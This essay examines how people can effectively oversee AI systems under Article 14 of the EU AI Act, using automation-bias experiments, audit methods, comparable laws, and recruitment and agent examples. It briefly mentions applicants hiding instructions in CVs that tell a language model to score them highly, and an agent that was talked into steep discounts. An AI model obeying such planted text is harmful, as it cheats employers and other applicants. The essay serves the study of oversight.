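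Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lesson on exam questions had failed. One reason was that the software described the AI's weaknesses imprecisely. Another was that Mozannar and colleagues had measured success by the combined accuracy of the person and the AI, and someone may know that an AI is unreliable on a question but still be unable to answer it themselves. Using the same lesson and questions, Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could anticipate when the AI would fail.

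By this measure, 18 of 20 participants improved. The size of the gain is uncertain because there was no control group, participants answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and they were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. On questions about general facts, the share of correct judgements rose from 13 to 87 per cent. On questions about moral scenarios, it fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because participants applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit.

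Stringham and colleagues chose the measure that comes closer to what Article 14(4)(a) requires. But anticipating a failure reduces the risk only if the overseer can then act on it. A caseworker who suspects that a flag on a rare illness is wrong, but cannot judge the illness herself, needs a medical officer to send the file to.

Stringham and colleagues also found that a better system may have fewer error patterns worth teaching. They counted a type of school mathematics problem as worth teaching if the model got it wrong at least one time in three. The older GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. Both models are now old, and other ways of grouping the problems might have revealed more patterns. Still, if errors become rarer and more scattered as systems improve, a provider can list every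 known limitation and help the overseer with only a few of the remaining mistakes.

### Help with the case on the screen

Another approach is to tell the overseer which outputs deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with training in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three other language models of different families. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

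This is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The design probably makes the traffic light look more effective than it is, because the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations and nothing led the other three models to make the same ones. Real mistakes often come from something misleading in the case itself. A smudged date, for example, might lead all four models to the same wrong answer, and the light would be green.

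The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. Neither showed the doctors how ChatGPT reaches a diagnosis. As with the woodpeckers and the odd apartment, people got a reason to look harder at particular cases. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar but more cautious account of the research on showing a language model's uncertainty. Some forms helped people rely on the model appropriately and others did not.

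Restricting the overseer's choices is a stronger form of help. In *Don't blame me*, the study of responsibility for a drone, 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble and had up to seven seconds to pick one of six responses. For three of the four groups, a simulated AI greyed out two, four or five of the responses, but never the right one. Cutting the options from six to four or two made no significant difference to how often people chose well, but cutting them to one did.

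That is surprising, since a person guessing blindly would be right one time in six with six options and half the time with two. Presumably the AI removed the worst options first, and hardly anyone would have picked those anyway. With one option left, people decided well because the AI had made the choice for them. Participants' comments showed that they knew what to base a decision on and could explain their choices, but they found the task hard. Seven seconds may be too short for understanding to help much.

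Sterz and colleagues report a more successful version, in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. On some tasks, people who had to choose from this set were more accurate. The method suits problems with many possible answers. A benefits claim is either proper or improper, so the set would contain one answer or both, and the caseworker would learn only whether the software's confidence was high.

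### Are people and AI better together?

All these experiments assume that a person can improve on the system. Ben Green questioned this assumption in an influential 2022 critique of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that policymakers take for granted, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, the policies themselves then do harm, because they allow public bodies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes up Green's argument.

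Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them hurt performance on decision-making tasks and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also hurt performance when the AI alone was better than people, and improved it otherwise. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion.

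*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrates how a person can make a system less accurate. The AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, at most 64 per cent of the final decisions would have been right.

In the trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the combination counts as a loss by Vaccaro's measure. But those doctors scored 27.5 points higher, after adjustment, than doctors without the model, which was a large gain for a patient who will see a doctor in any case. A combination can score lower than the AI alone and still improve whenever the AI does, so Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes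 does not follow.

This defence works better for medicine than for oversight. An overseer under Article 14 is there to reduce the system's risks, so we should compare the system with her to the system without her. By that comparison, Vaccaro's result counts against human oversight wherever the software is more accurate than the people checking it.

A better reply is that an overseer can lower average accuracy and still reduce risk. The caseworker may approve some improper claims by mistake but prevent refusals that would cost people their homes. Few of the experiments weigh one kind of error against the other. The law also has aims besides accuracy, such as making someone responsible for the decision, and a study of accuracy cannot show whether a human overseer serves them.

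There is some evidence of overseers doing well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a working AI system, whereas in *Don't blame me* and most of the trials with doctors, researchers invented the AI or its mistakes. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers classed 12 of those 120, or one in ten, as harm because the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction. That is a far better record than the radiologists had with the mammograms. However, the count leaves out cases the pathologists would also have got wrong without the AI, so it doesn't show how often they caught its errors.

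Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators identified automated systems' mistakes, and they describe the research overall as mixed, which seems fair. Green's critique is strongest against a rule that only requires a person to be involved, and Article 14 requires more. But the experiments give little reason to think that a provider makes the overseer effective just by supplying the five abilities on paper. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green proposed gathering evidence that people can oversee a kind of system before relying on them to do it.

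### From the laboratory to the benefits office

Time pressure varied widely between the experiments. The drone watchers had seven seconds, and the people judging beer reviews took about 17 seconds per review. The doctors in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or about twelve and a half minutes each, close to the twelve minutes the caseworker needs for a flag. They still lost 14 points to the planted errors, so having enough time does not by itself prevent automation bias. Most of the sessions were also short, so they reveal little about how a caseworker handles the ninetieth flag of the day, or how one works after two years of using the software.

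How often the AI is wrong also matters. The doctors saw wrong advice in half their cases, while the pathologists saw it about once in 44 readings. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested 577 people using an AI that drew diagrams and made mistakes on 10, 30 or 50 per cent of them. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

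In the first benefits office, almost three in four flags are wrong, so the caseworker's position is closer to the doctors' than to the pathologists'. She will probably learn quickly to distrust the flags, and the risk is that she stops looking closely at the 27 per cent that are right. The pathologist has the opposite problem, because it takes effort to doubt a prediction after 40 correct ones in a row.

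Laboratory participants often get feedback that the caseworker lacks. In the experiment with beer reviews, people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and could work out where the AI was weak. The caseworker hears about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant complains, and may never hear about an improper claim that she cleared. But she knows benefits law and can telephone a claimant or ask a colleague. An online worker who has a few minutes to judge a hotel review has none of these advantages. Experiments with crowdworkers may therefore underestimate how well professionals oversee AI, though the radiologists' results are a reason not to expect too much.

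The experiments are furthest from the aims of Article 14 when it comes to discrimination. They score single answers, but unfairness between groups appears only over many cases. In the first office, 196 of the 490 wrong flags fall on claims with letters from foreign doctors. If the caseworker overturns 80 per cent of the wrong flags on these claims and 80 per cent on the rest, 98 people still face wrongful refusal, and 39 of them have foreign letters. She has prevented most of the harm, but this group still suffers 40 per cent of what remains.

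To reduce that share, she would have to do better on the foreign letters than on the rest, so she must know that the software is weak on them. If she looked harder at those files and overturned 95 per cent of the wrong flags there, about 10 claimants with foreign letters would be wrongly refused instead of 39, and their share would fall to about 14 per cent. The experiments with woodpeckers and traffic lights give some reason to hope that people can use such information, provided they can judge the letters themselves.

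## How could anyone check that overseers understand?

Before the software company can sell its benefits system under the high-risk rules, it will have to declare that the system enables overseers to understand it. For most uses in Annex III, nobody outside the company will check that declaration before the sale.

### Who checks, and what they can see

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for uses such as education, hiring and public benefits follow a procedure called internal control. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* describes three steps, none of which requires the provider to watch anyone use the AI system. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process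 and its monitoring after the sale are consistent with that documentation.

Most of the evidence is therefore in the documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. It must also include signed and dated test reports, and the metrics used to measure accuracy and "compliance with other relevant requirements". Article 14 is one of those requirements, so an inspector could reasonably ask which metric the company used for it. But the annex requires this information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and the company might reply that nobody can measure understanding.

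The rules are stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. No such standard or specification covers Article 14 yet, so every such provider would need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

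Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, it could put ten border guards in front of the screen and plant some false matches, though it doesn't have to choose that test. The European Union's amending regulation gives the same power to the bodies that assess medical devices and other regulated products. But a notified body can only test people standing in for the product's real overseers, who start work after the sale.

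Market surveillance authorities act later, when real people are overseeing the system. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can also see the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed. An inspector could learn from the code how the software computes a score of 80, but not whether the caseworker reads it correctly. The EU's general market surveillance rules apply to deployers too, so the authority can ask the benefits office for its logs and its training records, which show who attended but not what they understood.

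An inspector could next question the caseworker. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, has the clearest power to do this. Since July 2026 its officials have been able to ask staff for oral or written explanations during an inspection and record the answers. But the AI Office supervises only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. Its exclusive competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If an office bought its software from a vendor, the national authority is in charge. The general rules do not list questioning staff among the powers that every national authority must have, though national law can add it.

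Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If that is not enough, Article 77 of the AI Act lets them ask the authority to organise a test of the system "through technical means". Such a test could run the same claims through the software with and without a foreign doctor's letter. This would expose the gap in wrong flags, but not whether the caseworkers correct for it.

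Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, but a regulator can observe only procedure, namely that someone was assigned and that training took place. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, calls procedure a poor proxy for capability and cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

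Bauer proposes a contract in which the provider promises to pay if oversight fails. The payment has to exceed the loss, because some failures will never be proved. If each failure costs the office €1,000 and it can prove only half of them, it needs €2,000 for each proven failure to cover its losses. By Bauer's account, courts in the United States and Austria will not enforce a payment much larger than the actual loss, while English courts may if the clause protects a legitimate interest. No court is known to have accepted human oversight as such an interest. The provider would also pay the office, so a claimant who lost a month's income would benefit only indirectly.

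### A checklist or an experiment

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible methods, from a checklist to an experiment with real overseers.

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This is quick, cheap and easy to repeat, but oversight can pass every item without reducing any risk. The doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI would have passed the item on training, yet planted errors still misled them. Langer and colleagues doubt that a longer list would solve this, since an auditor could keep adding items about skills or shift length indefinitely, at any level of detail. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check, or whether to do it only when there is evidence of a failure.

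In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare two versions of the screen. This produces evidence of whether overseers can do what the law requires. However, experiments need people with training in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not hold in another workplace. A software update or a change of staff may require a new test, and reliable conclusions often require several studies.

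The forced-error mode that AESIA recommends is a version of such an experiment that needs fewer resources, and the running example shows roughly how much time it takes. A caseworker who reviews 100 flags at twelve minutes each needs 20 hours. If 20 of the flags are planted errors and she catches 16, her measured hit rate is 80 per cent, but with so few errors her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Ten similar caseworkers would need 200 hours in total, and if they caught 160 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent.

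An experiment that takes two hundred hours of staff time is a serious expense for a town that commissions its own system, but a company that sells the same product to a hundred offices spends only two hours per customer. The objection that experiments cost too much is therefore much weaker for providers of widely sold products, although some of their customers will work very differently from the test group.

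Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems wrong, because a checklist usually gives a clear result, which may be mistaken. It would make more sense to require experiments where a missed error does the most harm, for example where someone could lose their income, and accept a checklist elsewhere.

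Neither method has a pass mark. If the ten caseworkers caught 60 per cent of the planted errors, nobody could say whether their oversight was "effective". Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always argue in hindsight that its own was the best possible. Honest companies, especially small ones without a compliance department, also suffer because they cannot tell when they have done enough. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias has the same problem. An experiment on fairness also requires someone to choose a definition of fairness first, because no system can satisfy every definition at once.

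### What a log can prove

Logs cost less than experiments and cover real work, so inspectors will probably rely on them heavily. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that many logs cannot be used to settle the questions that matter in law. The paper says a log can establish a legal fact only if it records both the legal category an event belongs to and the relation between events that the fact depends on.

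One of the paper's examples is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to do so when the decision was made. Suppose the benefits log records that the software flagged a claim at 9:12 and that user 47 refused it at 9:14. The log does not show whether user 47 had permission to clear the flag, whether clearing it would have released the money, or how long remained before payday. Making the log tamper-proof would guarantee that nobody had altered it, but would not add the missing information.

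Janssen presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient, because a well-structured log can still be incomplete or false. The planned test would give the same cases to three panels of experts. One would get a bare log, another a log with links between events, and the third a log with both the links and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial for this setting. The July 2026 version reports no results, but the core of the argument hardly depends on them, since nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it. The experiment could show how often experts fill the gaps from context.

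The criterion covers only yes-or-no facts about particular events, and Janssen explicitly excludes matters like explainability and transparency. Whether a caseworker "properly understands" a system seems closer to those excluded matters. A log that met the criterion could therefore prove that she was able to step in, but it could not prove that she knew when to do so.

Logs are more useful for disproving oversight than for proving it. If a proper review takes twelve minutes and one person closed 90 flags in three hours, an average of two minutes each, she cannot have reviewed them all properly. But a file may have stayed open for twelve minutes only because the reviewer was interrupted.

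Logs can also help measure discernment if they record both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took, as AESIA recommends. A medical officer could then re-decide a random sample of the flags that caseworkers let stand. In the first office, where a caseworker with a d′ of 2.1 left 260 flags standing and 98 of them were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain about 19 wrong ones. Sampling the overturned flags as well would show how often she cleared an improper claim. Unlike planted errors, the errors in these samples are the software's real mistakes, and she did not know that anyone was testing her.

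Checks like these would also help with the charge that companies use nominal oversight as cover. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe, without disclosing what the person does. They point to legal incentives such as a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company stood to gain by describing one. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets such a claim to ask what effect the person has and what the evidence is. If the person has no evident effect, they conclude, the claim is probably humanwashing.

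Asking what effect an overseer has had is a good check at a benefits office where the software makes hundreds of mistakes a month. It would be unfair to someone who watches a very reliable system, because even a competent overseer may have no visible effect for a year. In that case, planting an error would distinguish a competent overseer from one who doesn't understand the system.

Under the AI Act, a provider gains little by inventing an overseer, because adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Some other laws relax their rules when a competent person reviews the output, so they have had to define what makes a reviewer competent.

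### Laws that already judge the reviewer

In the United States, a 2016 statute excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate that software as a device (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The FDA issued the current version of this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a revision from 6 January.

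One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to enable professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

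The American test is based on the product and its maker's intention. No clinician has to show that she reviewed anything, and the experiment with cited sources suggests that many would not check carefully. The condition still separates good designs from bad ones. A caseworker can review the basis for a recommendation herself if she is shown "The sick note says 3 May and the employer says 13 May", but not if she is shown a score of 80. It is also sensible to consider urgency, since nobody can review independently in ten seconds.

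Medical devices go through a more demanding process under IEC 62366-1, the international standard on their usability engineering, published in 2015 and amended in 2020. The manufacturer describes the intended users and the place of use, and identifies how mistakes in using the device could cause harm. It tries out early designs and ends with a *summative evaluation*, which must produce objective evidence that people can use the finished interface safely. Normally, representative users work through the scenarios in which a mistake would do serious harm. If users would get training in practice, the test plan must state how much time passes between training and test, because people forget.

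The standard does not set a pass mark. When a participant makes a mistake, the manufacturer has to look for the cause in the design and decide whether it can reduce the risk further. These tests usually have few participants, and the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 for each group of users. If one user in ten would misread a screen, a group of 15 has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one who does. But if all 15 read it correctly, the true rate of misreading could be as high as 18 per cent. A test of this size is therefore better for finding faults in a screen than for measuring how often people make mistakes.

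The standard deals with mistakes in using a device, such as entering the wrong dose. A test designer following it could easily leave out mistakes of judgement, such as a doctor reading an AI's proposed dose correctly but wrongly agreeing with it.

California's rules come closest to testing the reviewer's own knowledge. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules do not apply if there is human involvement, which means that a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

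Under these regulations, the reviewer must *know* how to interpret the output, whereas Article 14 requires only that the provider enable her to interpret it correctly. But the regulations include no test of that knowledge, so the business initially decides whether its own reviewer qualifies. They apply to businesses but not public bodies, so they would cover a recruiter's CV-sorting tool but not one used by a benefits office.

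In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside it because some human is involved. The European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The involvement must be meaningful, not a "token gesture", and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. That answers Baum and Laux's worry that thoughtless approvals might formally satisfy the rule, though guidelines do not bind the courts.

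Courts have looked at what people actually did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score that a lender "draws strongly" on.

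On that reasoning, a claimant could argue that if caseworkers almost never overturn a flag, the flag is the real decision. But people also rarely overturn the output of a system that is nearly always right, so a court would have to ask what happened when the software was wrong. Article 22 may also change, because the Commission's wider digital package includes amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) described the amendments in August as still under negotiation.

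| Rule | What it tests | Main evidence | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | The product | What the software and labelling disclose | The software counts as a medical device |
| IEC 62366-1 | The product, through its users | Trials with representative users | The manufacturer looks for a cause and considers a redesign |
| California | The person and the review | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | Duties to give notice, access and usually an opt-out apply |
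| GDPR, Article 22 | The procedure as people carry it out | Authority, competence and influence on the result | The limits on automated decisions apply |

Under FDA, California and GDPR rules, a company can avoid stricter requirements by having a competent reviewer, so it has a reason to make its reviewers look more competent than they are. Under IEC 62366-1, a manufacturer must instead show, before selling a product, that people can use it. Article 14 is the same kind of requirement.

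### What Article 14 could borrow

A usability test is the best model for how a provider could check understanding. The company selling the benefits software could take scenarios from its own risk assessment, such as a misread date followed by a missed rent payment. It would recruit caseworkers from several offices and give them the training it plans to sell. A few weeks later, it would ask them to review flags that include known errors. The test would have to record when caseworkers agree with a wrong flag, as well as when they misread the screen. The company would not need new legal powers, because the AI Act already permits providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, alone or with future deployers.

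The missing threshold could come from the provider's own figures. Suppose the benefits company's risk assessment assumes that caseworkers catch 80 per cent of the errors, which leaves 98 people in the first office wrongly facing refusal. If caseworkers in the trial catch only 60 per cent, the figure is 196. The company must then improve the screen or the training, or justify a remaining risk twice as large. This avoids setting a single pass mark for hospitals and benefits offices, and an inspector can check it by comparing two numbers. It does not settle how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, but it stops a company from relying on an untested assumption about how many errors caseworkers catch.

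A provider that runs its own trial will be tempted to recruit unusually good caseworkers, and the caseworkers will know they are being tested, so the results will tend to make the product look better than it is. A market surveillance authority could correct for this by repeating the trial in an ordinary office, or by comparing the results with a sample of logged cases that have been decided again. If the caseworkers caught 80 per cent of errors in the trial and 45 per cent at work, either the trial was unrealistic or the office has given them too little time, and the authority could use the log to help work out which.

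California's three conditions would be a useful reading of Article 26(2), which covers deployers. An office would have to show that its caseworker can interpret the score, looks at the rest of the file, and can change the result. A short test with ten past claims would show whether she can interpret the score. The Uber ruling suggests what a court might ask an office without such evidence.

None of this requires amending the Act. The Commission must adopt guidance on monitoring systems after the sale, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could have an entry for how often overseers catch the system's errors. Article 43(6) also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm, and it would have little evidence without such figures.

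## Can anyone understand a general-purpose model or an agent well enough to oversee it?

A usability trial makes sense for the benefits software because that software only flags claims. Each flag is right or wrong, so the provider can count the errors and report them to the caseworker. Article 14 suits products like this, but it fits a large language model less well, because people can type anything into the model and use it both to rank job applicants and to draft speeches. An AI agent is harder still to oversee, because it may take hundreds of actions before anyone reviews them, and some, such as sending a letter, can't be undone.

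### A language model that ranks job applicants

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers. The team included staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their case is a recruitment system built on another company's language model, which the provider uses without further training. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Nobody has yet tried the checklist and questions on a working system, so it is not known whether they improve oversight.

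Testing the model on the task can supply much of ability (a), understanding the system's capacities and limitations. The provider can run a few thousand CVs through the system, change one detail at a time, such as the applicant's name, and record how the score changes. It can also score the same CV several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently. Suppose five runs give 71, 74, 75, 77 and 78. With that much variation, two equally suitable applicants would score at least two points apart more often than not, so the recruiter should not prefer a 76 to a 74. The recruiter can apply this without knowing anything about the network. One of the toolkit's questions is how the provider tells its customers about such meaningless differences.

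But the tests cover only the kinds of application the provider thought of. If 3,000 CVs produce no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 100 people among 100,000 applicants. Even that estimate holds only if next year's CVs resemble the sample. Applicants may use a layout nobody tried, or hide text telling the model to give them a top score.

Testing helps less with ability (c), interpreting the output. To explain what a score of 80 means, the provider needs to know which applicants were suitable, and an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The provider can compare the scores with the judgements of experienced recruiters, but then a high score means only that those recruiters would probably have rated the applicant highly, and it reflects any prejudices they have.

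A language model can also write a reason for its score. Although this looks like the kind of interpretation tool Article 14 mentions, the reason is another output of the model and may not describe what produced the score. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether they have considered this. The software can run a quick check on some reasons. If the written reason for a low score is a two-year gap in the CV, the software can remove the gap and score the CV again. If the score stays the same, the reason was probably wrong. This check works with any model, but not with reasons as vague as "limited leadership potential".

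Testing the model alone cannot show whether recruiters are aware of automation bias, which is ability (b). Overriding and stopping, abilities (d) and (e), depend mostly on the software around the model. The recruiter can easily remove a name from a shortlist of 20, but if 500 people applied, those most harmed by a mistake are among the 480 she never sees. The toolkit also raises the question of what happens to cases the system has already processed when someone halts it. In recruitment, a good answer would include reconsidering the rejected applications.

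### What the model's developer has to pass on

One company develops the language model, another builds the recruitment software and is its provider, and the employer is the deployer. Information about the system has to pass through all three to reach the recruiter.

| From | To | What the Act provides for | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Office and national authorities | Detailed documentation, including training methods and the reasons for design choices (Annex XI) | Providers of recruitment software do not receive it |
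| Model developer | Provider of the recruitment software | High-level information on the model, its development and its data (Annex XII) | Most of the detail above |
| Provider | Employer | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Whatever the provider never learned |
| Employer | Recruiter | Competence, training and support (Article 26) | The manual, if nobody passes it on |
| Employer | Applicant | Explanation of the system's role in a decision (Article 86) | Whatever the recruiter cannot explain |

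Punzi and colleagues argue that too much information is lost between the first two companies. Trade secrecy can reduce it further, yet the provider of the recruitment software remains responsible for showing that the finished product complies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that the Act's disclosure rules are not detailed enough. It argues that a provider needs detailed knowledge of how the model behaves to help people interpret outputs and detect failures.

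In principle, the Act entitles companies that build on a model to more information than its annexes list. Its preamble calls for these companies to have a "good understanding" of the model, and Gardhouse and colleagues point to a general duty to give them the information they need to comply. A recruitment software company could argue that this covers whatever its overseers have to know. But the documentation form in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the main guide for model developers, largely follows the annexes, so few developers are likely to offer more.

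Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement between the two companies on information, technical access and other help. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but the Office had published none when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. Without them, a small software company has to negotiate with a much larger one that has little reason to share its secrets.

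The recruiter probably loses less than this suggests. She doesn't need an account of the training method, and the provider can test how well the model ranks CVs, which the model developer may not have measured. Not being told about changes is a more serious loss. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the accuracy figures in the manual and the recruiter's experience of where the system goes wrong are both out of date. A provider should therefore insist on a fixed version and a warning before the developer withdraws it. If it cannot get these, it can at least score the same stored CVs every week and check whether the scores change.

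Some employers will paste CVs into a general-purpose assistant instead of using recruitment software. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines on classification that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. The human resources department might then have to give its own recruiters everything Article 14 requires. Under the July 2026 amendment, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the assistant's original provider must help with documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system to a high-risk use.

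This gives vendors of assistants a reason to add a disclaimer. But under the draft guidelines, a disclaimer does not keep the assistant itself out of the high-risk category if the vendor's examples or marketing promote such uses. A vendor that advertises its assistant for hiring but forbids that use in the small print would probably still be the provider of a high-risk system.

### When several parts count as one system

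A company could also try to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work among modules. One extracts data from CVs, another summarises them and a third ranks them, and the company claims that each performs only a narrow or preparatory task. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat such a combination as a single system if its joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The AI governance company Enzai adds that a module that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption when the whole configuration influences key aspects of the decision.

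The draft applies the same principle to agents whose "linked actions" together serve a high-risk purpose. According to a commentary published on Mondaq, the passage is aimed directly at modular and agentic designs.

To oversee such a system, the recruiter has to understand how its modules work together. The summariser may be accurate 95 per cent of the time and the ranking module may be excellent, but if the summariser tends to drop voluntary work, the ranking will disadvantage people who returned to work after raising children. Tests of each module could miss this, so the provider has to test the whole chain. It is less clear who the provider is when an employer connects three vendors' agents itself. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may answer this.

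### Agents that outpace their overseers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes that an overseer can follow a system's relevant behaviour as it happens, and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. The first assumption fails if agents work faster than people, in large numbers, and hand tasks to one another. It also fails because nobody understands very well how agents reach decisions. The second assumption fails because a shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone foresaw those events, and returning to a safe state is possible only if one exists.

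Suppose the employer replaces its ranking software with an agent that reads 500 applications, looks up the applicants online, writes to former employers and sends invitations and rejections. At six actions per applicant, it would take 3,000 actions, perhaps within an hour. A recruiter who spent ten seconds checking each action would need more than eight hours. By the time she found a wrongly rejected applicant and pressed the stop button, that person might have taken another job.

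Ability (a) is also difficult because an agent's limitations are hard to list. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to demand, but it sold metal cubes below cost and could be talked into steep discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have become far more capable since, but the experiment still shows a problem for overseers. Good results in one office did not carry over to the next, and an agent's provider usually has results only from settings other than the overseer's own.

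The legal side of the argument is weaker. Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, but does not require someone to watch each action. Ability (d) covers decisions to disregard, override *or* reverse an output, so it may be enough that the recruiter can cancel a letter before it goes out. Halting in a safe state does not have to undo what has already happened. If a provider cannot build even these controls into an agent that rejects applicants, the Act does not allow it to sell the agent for that purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues regard the mismatch as a flaw in the Act, but product laws regularly keep products off the market if they cannot meet a safety requirement. Their practical point is stronger, that oversight may be so burdensome that the agent is no longer worth using.

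They also argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. This is doubtful, because the measures are part of the instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

### Making an agent easier to oversee

The most promising solution is to restrict what the agent may do, so that the overseer needs to understand less. If the agent can draft letters but not send them, and can read applications but not search the internet, the recruiter does not have to predict everything a language model might do with email or internet access. Choosing the limits takes more expertise than overseeing an agent that has them, but an engineer can do it once, before the system is sold and without time pressure.

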